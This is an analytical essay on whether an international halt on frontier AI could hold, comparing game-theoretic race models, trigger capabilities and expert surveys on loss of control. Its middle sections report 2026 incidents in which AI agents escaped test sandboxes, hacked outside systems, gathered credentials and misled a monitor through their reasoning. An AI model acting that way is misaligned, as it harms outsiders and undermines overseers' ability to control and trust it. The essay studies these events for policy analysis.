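In this model, two states that pause are still competing to build superintelligence, but with perfect safety. At parity, each has an even chance of getting the whole prize at no risk. That is much more attractive than a real halt, during which nobody gets the prize.

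A real halt would change both thresholds. Take W = 1, so that a safe win is worth 1 and a safe defeat 0, and suppose the state values a halt at h on the same scale. If a lone defector is sure to beat a rival that has stopped, the state keeps the halt when C is above (0.85 − h)/0.15. A state that values a halt half as much as victory (h = 0.5) keeps it when C is above 2.3, while a dissatisfied state with h = 0.2 keeps it only when C is above 4.3. The threshold therefore depends heavily on how well a state can live with the status quo, which the model does not include.

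If the rival is racing, the change is larger. A state that has really stopped can't win, so the rival does, and the chance of catastrophe is 15% whether or not the state joins the race. The threshold of 8.9 disappears and joining is always better. In the original model, a pausing state reduces the danger because it may still win with its own safe system, which a state under a real halt doesn't have. The threshold returns only if a second racer adds risk in some other way, for instance if the loser goes on to build an uncontrolled superintelligence of its own. Roussel and his co-authors leave that possibility to future work.

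They also assume that both states know the risk is 15%. Suppose one of two equal states, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, believes that racing carries a 5% risk but would give it the same gain in speed. It will break a mutual pause unless C is above 6.8. The threshold is 1.6 for a state that believes the risk is 15%, and 0.3 for one that believes it is 30%. Two governments that agree on how bad loss of control would be can therefore have opposite incentives. The model omits such differences of belief and domestic politics, such as a ruling party's need to win the next election.

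At C = 2, two equal states can sustain a full pause because their only alternative is a large, dangerous jump to a race at 85% safety. If a state could instead lower its safety from 100% to just 99%, then by the same formula it would gain from doing so unless C was above 3.8. Between equal states, the first bit of extra speed is the most tempting because it adds the most to the chance of winning.

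The pause does not hold if both states can choose any level of safety, as Emery-Xu and colleagues allow. With the same preferences (C = 2, W = 1) and the same role for luck, two equal states that know each other's capability both choose a safety level of 60%. The chance of disaster is then 40%, although each state considers a disaster twice as bad as winning is good.

Setting C above 1 is less of a departure from Armstrong and colleagues' model than Roussel and his co-authors suggest, because only the relative sizes of the payoffs affect the choice. The combination of C and W in Roussel and his co-authors' model is equivalent to an enmity of W/(1 + C), which is one third in this example. The important difference is the two-way choice. Emery-Xu and his co-authors prove that their model has only one stable outcome when capabilities are public, so it can't produce a trust dilemma.

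Which version is more realistic probably depends on the wording of the agreement. Roussel and his co-authors argue that governments in practice choose between a few coarse policies. A ban on training runs above a fixed size is close to such a choice, because a government either obeys it or doesn't. A promise to develop AI with adequate safety encourages the small violations that make the pause break down.

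### A race that lasts for years

Abraham and colleagues, at the American research organization RAND, model two countries that each develop AGI at either a baseline or an accelerated pace. One of them is certain to develop it first. If either accelerates, both suffer a fixed loss, which represents the extra danger.

The outcome depends on whether the temptation to accelerate exceeds the shared cost. Suppose accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%, and being first is worth 6 more than being second. The temptation to accelerate is then 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. If the shared cost is below 1.8, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 1.8, the two countries can also settle on the baseline pace, provided each trusts the other to do so. Since accelerating can't raise the chance of being first by more than 50 percentage points, they can always do this when the shared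 cost is more than half the advantage of being first. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* therefore describes a prisoner's dilemma only when the perceived danger is small compared with the advantage of being first.

A second version of the model runs over many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, the countries earn from ordinary progress in AI. Suppose the temptation exceeds the shared cost by 1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the baseline pace is stable when it earns a country at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, the baseline pace has to earn at least 1 more. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when AGI is more likely to arrive soon, which supports the worry that the temptation to defect is strongest when a halt takes effect.

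It is also doubtful that the slower pace would earn more. A country that accelerates alone would probably have better products and a stronger army in the meantime. If so, the interim earnings are one more reason to defect.

In many repeated games, players cooperate because they fear retaliation. That threat is weaker in an AI race because a defector may reach AGI, which ends the game, before the other side can respond. Abraham and her co-authors find that the threat can still sustain cooperation if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and players do better under mutual restraint than under mutual acceleration.

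*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, begins with a bleaker game in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only once Root includes the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology. Loss of control is only part of those risks, so the result only partly supports the reply to the defection objection. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue without a formal model in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that any analysis that ignores loss of control is "drastically incomplete".

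Standard investment theory predicts that people facing great uncertainty will wait. Tan's *The Suicide Region* asks why the United States and China are instead speeding up, even though they acknowledge that AI could cause a global catastrophe. It explains this by treating the race as a contest to move first, in which the players' own decisions determine the existential risk.

### Where the models agree and differ

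| Model | What each side chooses | Can both sides stop building? | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Any level of safety | No | A race, with more corner-cutting at higher enmity |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Any level of safety | No | A race, usually safer when luck matters more |
| Katzke and Futerman | Build or hold back | Yes | Mutual restraint or a race |
| Roussel and colleagues | Race, or build with full safety | No | At parity: a race, either one, or a pause, as C rises |
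| Abraham and colleagues | Baseline or accelerated pace | No | A race at low cost, either one at high cost |

All five models support the weak version of the reply. The worse a disaster is compared with defeat, the less a state gains by taking risks. Emery-Xu and his co-authors prove that a higher average cost of disaster never makes a race less safe, whatever the states know about each other. But in every model, a state that fears disaster still takes the risk under some conditions.

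The dispute over whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma is mostly about how large the shared loss is relative to what a lone defector stands to gain. Katzke and Futerman assume that the loss is large. Abraham and Roussel, with their co-authors, calculate how large it has to be for the race to be a trust dilemma, and both find that either game is possible.

Whether a state would hold back while its rival raced depends on how much risk a second racer adds. In the RAND model, a second racer adds no risk, so a country that expects its rival to accelerate always accelerates too. Roussel and his co-authors find that a high enough C can keep a state from following its rival, but only because the pausing state in their model may still win the race.

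The number of states is another source of disagreement. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, cites the economist Thomas Schelling's argument that the incentive to defect grows with the number of players. In the models Schelling had in mind, a fixed total harm is divided among everyone, so with more players each defector bears a smaller share. That reasoning fits pollution but not an AI system that ruins every country, because each of ten states would suffer as much as each of two. More states could still make a halt harder to keep, since each would have more rivals to worry about.

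Dasdan classes AI development among the "structural tragedies", in which each actor does better by defecting whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off when all defect. The individual advantage from defecting is one of the conditions for using this label, so it has to be shown separately. The strong reply is that this advantage does not exist.

None of the five models includes a trigger capability. They hold the value of winning and the danger of racing constant, whereas a trigger capability might raise both. Whether the temptation to defect then grew or shrank would depend on which rose faster, and this may differ between AI that automates research and AI that helps make weapons.

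## Which trigger capabilities endanger their owner

Some trigger capabilities threaten their owner far more than others. AI that automates AI research, copies itself to new machines or evades oversight is dangerous mainly because its owner might lose control of it, whereas AI that hacks or helps to make biological weapons is dangerous mainly to its targets. A state that breaks a halt to get a better hacking model may therefore face less risk from its own work than a state that does so to automate AI research.

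Proposals for regulation usually cover both kinds. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Amodei includes automated research because it could accelerate the other three.

### Automated AI research

Much of the evidence that AI could soon automate its own development comes from *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic gives each model it releases a program that trains a small AI system, and asks the model to make the program run as fast as possible. In May 2025 its best model achieved a speedup of about 3 times, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

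In another experiment, a group of Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

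If AI could do the whole job, Anthropic expects that the supply of computing power would set the pace of progress. That prospect attracts states, but faults could compound from one generation to the next. Anthropic also describes a better outcome, in which the models are reliable enough to solve the alignment problem themselves or wise enough to stop. It says this is one of the things it is least certain about, and that people may fail to build the tools that would show them which outcome they are heading toward.

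Claude already writes code faster than Anthropic's staff can review it, so the company has Claude review every proposed change as well. When Anthropic tested this automated reviewer on past code, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. A fault that the writer and the reviewer share could still get past both. A state racing in secret would be under more pressure to rely on such checks, because it would have fewer human reviewers and less time.

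With automated research, the chance of losing control (p) and the damage if it happens (L) probably both rise as the work goes on, because people understand less of each new generation of AI and each generation is more powerful. The expected loss, which offsets the gain from defecting, is probably larger than for any other trigger, but so is the gain.

### Self-copying and evasion of oversight

A state gets little direct benefit from a model that can copy itself without permission or hide its actions from its overseers. These capabilities might help in an attack on an enemy's networks, but a government would much rather have a model that stays where it is put and reports honestly. The objection that trigger capabilities are also the most valuable ones is therefore weak here, since the model's other capabilities would be what tempts the state.

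The abilities to spread to other machines and to evade monitoring turn an ordinary fault into a loss of control. Owners can switch off a faulty model that runs only on their own servers, but not one that has spread to machines they don't know about. If the model can also evade monitoring, they may not learn of the fault until it is too late to act.

However, neither ability causes harm unless the model is inclined to use it against its owner's wishes. Premise 1 requires both the ability and the inclination, but a test for the trigger might detect only the ability. A state that believed it had trained its model to behave could accept the test result and still put p near zero. So the offset is strong only for a state that suspects its model is misaligned.

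### Hacking and biological weapons

Of the trigger capabilities, hacking has the most obvious value to a state today. In the first weeks of an Anthropic security project, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. Amodei wrote that the model proved AI systems were "tools of global and national strategic consequence". Gordon Goldstein's 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, cites a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency to work on offensive operations.

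The owner can still be harmed if a spy steals the model, an employee misuses it, the victim of an attack retaliates, or the model acts on its own against the owner's wishes. Only the last is a loss of control, so only it counts toward the offset. The others are ordinary risks of owning a weapon. They may also deter a state, but governments have long experience with them and familiar remedies for each. A state can guard the model better against theft and misuse, and it can avoid retaliation by keeping the model in reserve.

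Theft also reduces the gain from defecting. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who believe espionage would make any lead in AI short-lived. If they are right, a rival would soon steal the model that a defector trained.

A hacking model makes a state safer in one respect, because it can find holes in the state's own software, as well as an enemy's, so that the state can repair them. A government that expects others to have such models may consider it reckless to be without one. When humans closely direct the hacking, the risk of losing control does little to offset the strong temptation to defect, which makes this the hardest trigger for the reply to address.

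Releasing a biological weapon can endanger the attacker too, because a pathogen that spreads from person to person doesn't stop at a border. The attacker might try to vaccinate its own population first, but it couldn't do so on a large scale without attracting attention, and the pathogen might mutate. But owning a model that could help design such a pathogen, even for years, carries no risk of infection.

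The more realistic danger to the owner is that somebody else gets hold of the model. In October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported on an attempt to make openly available protein models safer by leaving dangerous data out of their training. This worked well, but further training might undo it. Someone who stole a model's weights could presumably try to retrain it in the same way.

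So the offset is weak for biological weapons too. But a state that already has nuclear weapons probably gains little from a weapon it can't aim, so it has little temptation to defect. Governments also share an interest in keeping such help away from terrorists. A halt with this trigger may therefore hold even if governments don't fear losing control of AI.

### Mixed cases

The hacking model described so far does what a person tells it, one step at a time. Waiting for the person makes it slow, and a military under pressure would want a model that can carry out a whole operation alone. The skills that get an autonomous agent into an enemy's network could also get it out of its owner's test environment.

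According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, safety experts took the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents as a sign that the company's models had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its own safety policy. The break-in was therefore evidence both that OpenAI had a valuable weapon and that it had trouble controlling it. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, relays Amodei's much larger fear that rogue agents could take over the entire internet, perhaps as soon as six months after he wrote in September.

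The offset is moderate for an autonomous hacking agent. The owner depends on the same internet as everyone else, and its own systems are the closest to the agent. But the owner could probably recover from most failures by disconnecting and rebuilding machines, unless the agent could also copy itself faster than people could find the copies.

Automated research can also combine with weapons. Goldstein suggests that a self-improving system could design biological agents nobody has thought of, or keep altering its attacks as it moved through a military network. An owner that wants such a system only as a weapon still faces the full danger of automated research.

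At the other extreme, a narrow tool such as a model that predicts protein shapes has no plans and takes no actions, so its owner can hardly lose control of it, however dangerous its results are in the wrong hands. A state can therefore choose, to some extent, how much risk it takes. Suppose hacking capabilities trigger a halt, and a defector goes on to train better general-purpose models. Those models will also get better at research and at working alone, and the added risk of losing control will offset more of the incentive to defect. A defector that trains only a specialized hacking tool avoids most of that danger but also gives up most of the wider benefits.

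The table gives a rough judgment for each case.

| Trigger capability | What the ability itself is worth to a state | Main danger to the owner | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | A great deal | Faults compound until nobody can correct them | Strong |
| Self-copying | Little | The owner can't switch off every copy | Strong if the model is misaligned |
| Evasion of oversight | Little | The owner notices a fault too late | Strong if the model is misaligned |
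| Hacking under human direction | A great deal | Theft or retaliation | Weak |
| Hacking by an autonomous agent | A great deal | The agent attacks systems the owner relies on | Moderate |
| Help with biological weapons | Little, for a nuclear power | Theft, or an outbreak that spreads back | Weak |

### Where a defector might stop

A defector might accept all this and still think it could stop before the dangerous step. It could train a model but not use it, or use it only inside its own laboratories and never give it to the military.

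Suppose, hypothetically, that training carries a 2% chance of loss of control, internal use a further 3% and military deployment a further 5%, and that winning safely is worth 1. The total risk is about 9.7%, so a state that expects to proceed through military deployment keeps the halt if its loss from losing control is above about 9.3. If it could instead stop after training and hold the model in reserve, which it values at 0.5, the risk would be only 2%, and it would defect unless its loss was above 24.5. A state whose loss is between 9.3 and 24.5 therefore breaks the halt only because it believes it can stop early.

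Stopping early defeats the purpose of automated research, because the model is of little use until it does research. That requires running many copies of it inside the project with access to code and computers, which is what creates the danger. A hacking model is easier to hold in reserve, since its owner needs it only when there is somebody to attack.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) casts doubt on the assumption that training is almost harmless. In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI was training a research model it did not intend to release. The company meant many of the agents in this training to work without internet access or contact with each other, but before the end of the month, agents had found ways around both restrictions. Modern training has models carry out tasks on real computers, so a model can act in the world before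 anyone has decided to use it.

An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't understand how extensive it was. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing, and the agents got out again within days. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to their hacking test. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

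The consequences for OpenAI were limited. Customer data and products were unaffected, but the company locked away the model's weights and paused a major kind of training on its latest models. In late August, its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. A state in a race would dislike such a delay, but the prospect of losing a few months would hardly deter it from trying to win.

Even a small failure of control might also expose a secret defector. Hugging Face publicly reported the intrusion on July 16, three days before OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm. A state in the same position could find that inspectors had already learned of its hidden project.

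OpenAI's account also gives a defector some grounds to believe that being more careful would be enough. The company ran these tests without the safeguards it uses in its public products. In later trials, the instructions and software around its public chatbot could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also believes that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI already had much of this protection and left it off, partly because it wanted to see what the models could do. A state that trains a model to hack would have the same reason to remove the safeguards.

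There is less evidence of trouble when models do everyday work inside AI companies. Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed case (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, which are older than the models involved in the July incidents.

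Military deployment brings dangers that a laboratory can largely avoid, because an enemy is trying to make the system fail. Rendall and his co-authors point to extensive evidence that people can manipulate frontier models with crafted inputs. They also worry that officials may trust the system's judgment too much in a crisis, when there is little time to question it. Most of these failures would be mistakes or enemy successes rather than losses of control. The risk of such failures gives a state good reason to deploy carefully, but not necessarily to stop training.

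### Other failures of control in 2026

After OpenAI's disclosure, other developers looked for similar cases. Anthropic has reported four incidents in which Claude models entered real systems belonging to outsiders. All four occurred during hacking exercises built by the same contractor. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, and it used a password or key from one of them to enter a security company's database.

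In a similar case, Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another organization's systems during testing (Fortune, 2026). The contractor, Irregular, had accidentally given the model internet access. Irregular denied that this was a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). A sandbox is a closed-off environment for running software safely.

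A report on WUWM (2026), a public radio station in Milwaukee, attributed the Meta incident to human error. The model had been told to hack something, and because of someone else's mistake it hacked the wrong thing. A letter from US Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) treated the events at all three companies as AI escaping human control. The radio report is closer to the truth about how Meta's and Anthropic's models reached the internet, but OpenAI's agents found their own way onto it.

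Human error only partly explains what happened next. Anthropic also thought at first that its incidents were mostly operational failures, and that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated, but it later changed its mind. When researchers replayed the worst incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on and stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned its way to a convenient belief and been reckless about the harm it might do. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

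The model's explanations also weakened oversight. When Anthropic ran one of its newer monitoring tools on the record of the incident, the tool missed it because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic found no sign that Claude was trying to hide anything. A model can evidently mislead its owner without trying to, so a test for deliberate evasion would miss part of the problem.

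The UK institute also had trouble controlling models during its own tests, a rare case involving a government. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safety filters, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In 122 attempts at two hacking exercises, it counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, a figure the programmer Simon Willison quotes from the institute's technical paper. In the most serious instance, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project, using fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The attempt failed, and the institute knows of no real harm.

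In October the institute published a longer investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which recreated the exercise as a simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results, so a state could not count on avoiding it by choosing a different developer.

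These incidents support premise 1 in a modest form, since they show that capable organizations can fail to control their own models before release. The evidence for premise 2 is weaker because most of the damage fell on outsiders, and the agents clearly took over part of the developer's own systems only at OpenAI. Anthropic discovered its incidents only in the records of finished tests, and one had gone unnoticed for months. But no company reported a model it could not stop, so the incidents were not loss of control in the strict sense.

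The incidents also don't show that a failure would be catastrophic. Anthropic found that its models never pursued anything beyond the exercise they had been given, and that no model worked with another. A search of about 481 million records found no other case as bad. Some of OpenAI's agents went further. They stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access for the group, while others refused to take part. That is more worrying, but these agents were far from able to defeat their owner. The strong reply often needs a very large L, and these events support one only if we assume that much more capable models will fail in similar ways and that people will then be unable to stop them.

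### The skeptics' reading

Many people doubt this assumption, especially for automated research. Scientific American's coverage of Anthropic's June report quoted Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, complaining of a "hype train" around self-improvement. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he expected AI to keep progressing, perhaps faster, but saw no cause for concern.

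Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a more developed case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take self-improvement seriously. But they see a widening gap between open-ended tasks and tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has advanced rapidly. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected them.

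Some of Anthropic's data fits this view. The speedup test and the safety experiment both had a score to maximize. Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and judged that Mythos Preview would have chosen a better next step 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, its models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Anthropic replies that most progress comes from steady experimentation rather than brilliant ideas, so AI could greatly speed up research even if people still chose the problems.

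Kapoor and his co-authors also argue that the speed at which people and organizations adapt will limit how fast AI changes society. They see alignment as one of several defenses and think the most neglected is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover. If they are right, loss of control is less likely to be ruinous, which weakens the reply. But slow adaptation would also delay a defector's attempt to turn a better model into military or economic power. That would reduce the gain from defecting, so a halt might be no harder to keep.

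A halt is in more danger from a government that expects AI to bring rapid and decisive power but trusts its own engineers to contain it. Such a government sees the full gain from defecting but very little of the loss-of-control risk that would offset it. It could cite the 2026 incidents in support, since none was catastrophic and better safeguards would probably have prevented some.

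## Beliefs about whether advanced AI can be controlled

A government estimating p, the chance of losing control if it defects alone, has to judge how likely its AI is to act against its wishes, and how likely its safeguards are to fail if that happens. Suppose it puts these at 40% and 25%, which gives a p of 10%. If losing control is ten times as bad as winning is good, the break-even risk is about 9.1%, so this government keeps the halt. A second government also puts the first chance at 40% but thinks its safeguards would fail only 5% of the time, so its p is 2% and it defects.

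A government can be deterred even if it thinks the pessimists are probably wrong. If it gives a one-third chance to the pessimists' estimate of p, 30%, and a two-thirds chance to the optimists' estimate, 1%, its overall estimate is about 10.7%. Uncertainty can therefore support restraint, provided leaders weigh both views instead of following the adviser they prefer.

Nobody has a reliable way to calculate p. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) argues that people don't even have clear frameworks for thinking about what would happen if AI systems designed their own successors. Governments will have to rely heavily on expert opinion, and experts disagree.

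### Surveys of experts

The best-known evidence comes from AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023. All of them had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Randomly chosen groups estimated the chance of human extinction, or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, from one of three causes:

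| Cause | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The last question is the closest to p, but a researcher who answered 10% might put p higher, for two reasons. The question includes the possibility that nobody ever builds such AI, whereas p assumes that a state goes ahead. The question also excludes any loss of control that humanity could recover from.

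The answers are also inconsistent. The group that considered only extinction caused by an inability to control AI gave a higher median than the group that considered extinction caused by AI in any way, which includes the first possibility. Wording can have a much larger effect. Grace and her co-authors cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when the question included examples of other unlikely events.

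Most respondents thought control would be difficult. Fifty-seven percent called the alignment problem harder than other problems in AI, and only 20% thought that users in 2028 would probably be able to learn the true reasons for an AI system's choices. As AI improved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which respondents gave it a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but their median estimate of the danger from being unable to control it stayed at 10%.

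Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly expect more harm from losing control of AI, which would make a halt easier to keep. They cite open letters, new government safety institutes and a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future. This is mostly evidence that more people consider the danger serious, and it doesn't show that experts consider loss of control more likely.

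Only 15% of the researchers Grace and her co-authors contacted took part, so the sample may be unrepresentative. In the final version (2025), they report checks for such bias. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

Optimism about safety may also come from not having studied it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. Learning about the problem might make people worry, or worried people might be more likely to study it. Either way, a government that wants reassurance can find well-qualified researchers who are less worried.

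It could also point to a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that her team's results suggest researchers are not concerned about this threat. The two surveys may be compatible, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance when asked for a number may still worry more about other things.

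More recent studies suggest greater concern, but none measures p. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, only 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, though that was a different question.

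*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts in late 2025. They thought 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. With practical safety measures, the number fell to five. But the study's examples of a catastrophe included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a great power could survive, so a government might accept a considerable risk of such a loss in return for a decisive lead.

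The survey that comes closest to the choice a defector would face polled national security professionals. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reports that a majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of AI leadership. According to the full report, a third expected AI to be operating irretrievably beyond human control within ten years. The survey had only 111 respondents, including former officials and retired officers, so it is weak evidence of what a serving government would do. The Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence, supported the survey.

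### The most optimistic state

A halt needs every state that could build frontier AI to be worried enough to comply, so a high average level of worry across states is not sufficient. Suppose there are five such states, and each independently has an 80% chance of judging the risk too high to defect. The chance that none defects is 0.8^5, or about 33%.

| Chance that each state judges the risk too high | None of two states defects | None of five states defects |
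|---|---|---|
| 51% | 26% | 3% |
| 80% | 64% | 33% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% |

In the 2023 survey, 51% of researchers (first row) put the chance of catastrophe from inability to control AI at 10% or more. If each government followed one randomly chosen researcher and had a break-even risk of 9.1%, a halt between two states would probably fail. Governments consult more than one person, so their estimates should vary less than those of individual researchers.

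Rendall and colleagues connect this problem with the "unilateralist's curse", an idea from the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg. The philosophers' 2016 paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describes a hypothetical case in which scientists have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the discovery might help people develop defenses or help someone make a weapon. Every scientist wants to do what is best for the world, but any one of them can publish alone. The decision therefore falls to whoever views publishing most favorably, and the larger the group, the more likely it is that someone's view is badly mistaken.

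Because states are not altruists, they may disagree about a halt even when they agree on the risk. Two governments may both put the chance of losing control of advanced AI at 10%, but one may want victory more or fear catastrophe less. Better evidence would correct a mistaken estimate of the risk, but not this difference in what they want.

The calculation also assumes that the states judge independently, which they do not. If all five states always reached the same verdict, the chance that none defected would be 80% instead of 33%. If they reached a common verdict half the time and judged separately the other half, the chance would be about 56%.

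Governments' estimates probably overlap a good deal, because their scientists read the same research and the failures of 2026 were public. AI advisers that give similar answers could bring the estimates closer still. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the question from Grace's survey, and almost all of them named loss of control as the most likely cause. But each state also has secret test results and knows its own safeguards best. A government might accept the public evidence about other developers' failures and still believe that its own laboratory would do better.

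Governments that share evidence may all misread it in the same way. If a faulty test persuaded all five governments that the risk was low, all five might defect.

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should share what they know and give weight to others' judgment. A scientist who sees that nobody else has published has some reason to doubt that publishing is wise. A state in a halt can't infer as much from its rivals' restraint, since they may be holding back only because they agreed to or because they fear inspection. States would therefore have to exchange their risk estimates and the evidence behind them, which is difficult when the evidence comes from secret models.

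The number of states matters less while only the United States and China could plausibly win. Rendall and his co-authors cite a 2020 study that found 72 artificial general intelligence projects in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could compete at the frontier. But Rendall and his co-authors expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so a long halt may have to restrain many more participants.

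Even two states have more chances to become optimistic as time passes. A new president or party leader may reconsider the risk, and so may an existing one who gets new advice. If each state independently has a 98% chance of staying worried enough each year, the chance that both do so throughout five years is about 82%, and over 20 years it is about 45%.

### A defector with time to spare

A state that defects alone may think it can avoid the dangers of a race because, with its rivals stopped, it can test each model thoroughly before training the next. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar argument for an American lead, which Rendall and colleagues quote. He argued that the United States could give up part of a "healthy lead" to do extra work on alignment.

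Suppose a state thinks an open race carries a 15% risk of losing control, and that half of that risk comes from haste. For a project without competitors, it would put p at 7.5%, which is below the 9.1% break-even risk, so it would defect. This is awkward for advocates of a halt, who often argue that competition makes AI dangerous. The more a government blames competition for the risk, the safer it may think its own project would be without competitors.

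One answer is that a secret project loses outside review and talent, because it can't recruit openly or publish its methods for other researchers to criticize. Some of the people it needs may support the halt and report what they know or refuse to join. An outsider is also less likely to spot a failure first, as Hugging Face did in July 2026.

The defector also has less time than it seems, because inspectors may find the project. If they have a 10% chance of discovering it each month, a one-year project has about a 28% chance of finishing in secret, while a more careful project that takes two years has about an 8% chance. Once rivals find out, they may start racing again, putting the defector under the pressure it hoped to avoid. Good inspections therefore discourage defection partly by making it harder to keep a project secret long enough to proceed carefully.

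Secret projects can still attract talented people. The Manhattan Project recruited many of the world's best physicists, although this was in wartime and most of them thought they were racing Nazi Germany. A government with enough money and authority could probably staff a secret AI project too, particularly if it could persuade its scientists that the other side was cheating.

A more serious difficulty is that losing outside review deters a government only if its leaders recognize the loss. The managers of a secret project have reason to reassure their superiors, and few outsiders could contradict them. Secrecy could therefore increase the danger while making leaders less worried about it.

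### Safety research during a halt

Most proposals for a halt would use the time for research on making AI safer. If the research succeeds, the probability of losing control falls, so the shared risk offsets less of the gain from defecting. Defecting could then become worthwhile for a state well before the remaining risk was low enough for the rest of the world.

The earlier worked example can show how this might happen. A state values winning safely at 1, a rival's safe win at −1, and loss of control at −10. Suppose the risk of losing control starts at 20% if one state races alone, safety research halves that risk every five years, and the risk if both race is always one and a half times as high. The next table shows how sure a state would have to be of its rival's compliance before it would keep the halt itself.

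| Years since the halt began | Risk if one state races alone | How sure the state must be of its rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | Keeps the halt regardless |
| 2 | 15% | 12% |
| 4 | 11% | 54% |
| 5 | 10% | 80% |
| 6 | 9% | Defects regardless |

In the fifth year, a small suspicion is enough to break the halt, and by the sixth it fails even if states trust each other completely. Defection at that point would still expose every country to about a 9% chance of loss of control. This example holds the state's gain from winning constant. If computing power kept growing during the halt, as in Gan's model, that gain might rise and the halt might fail sooner.

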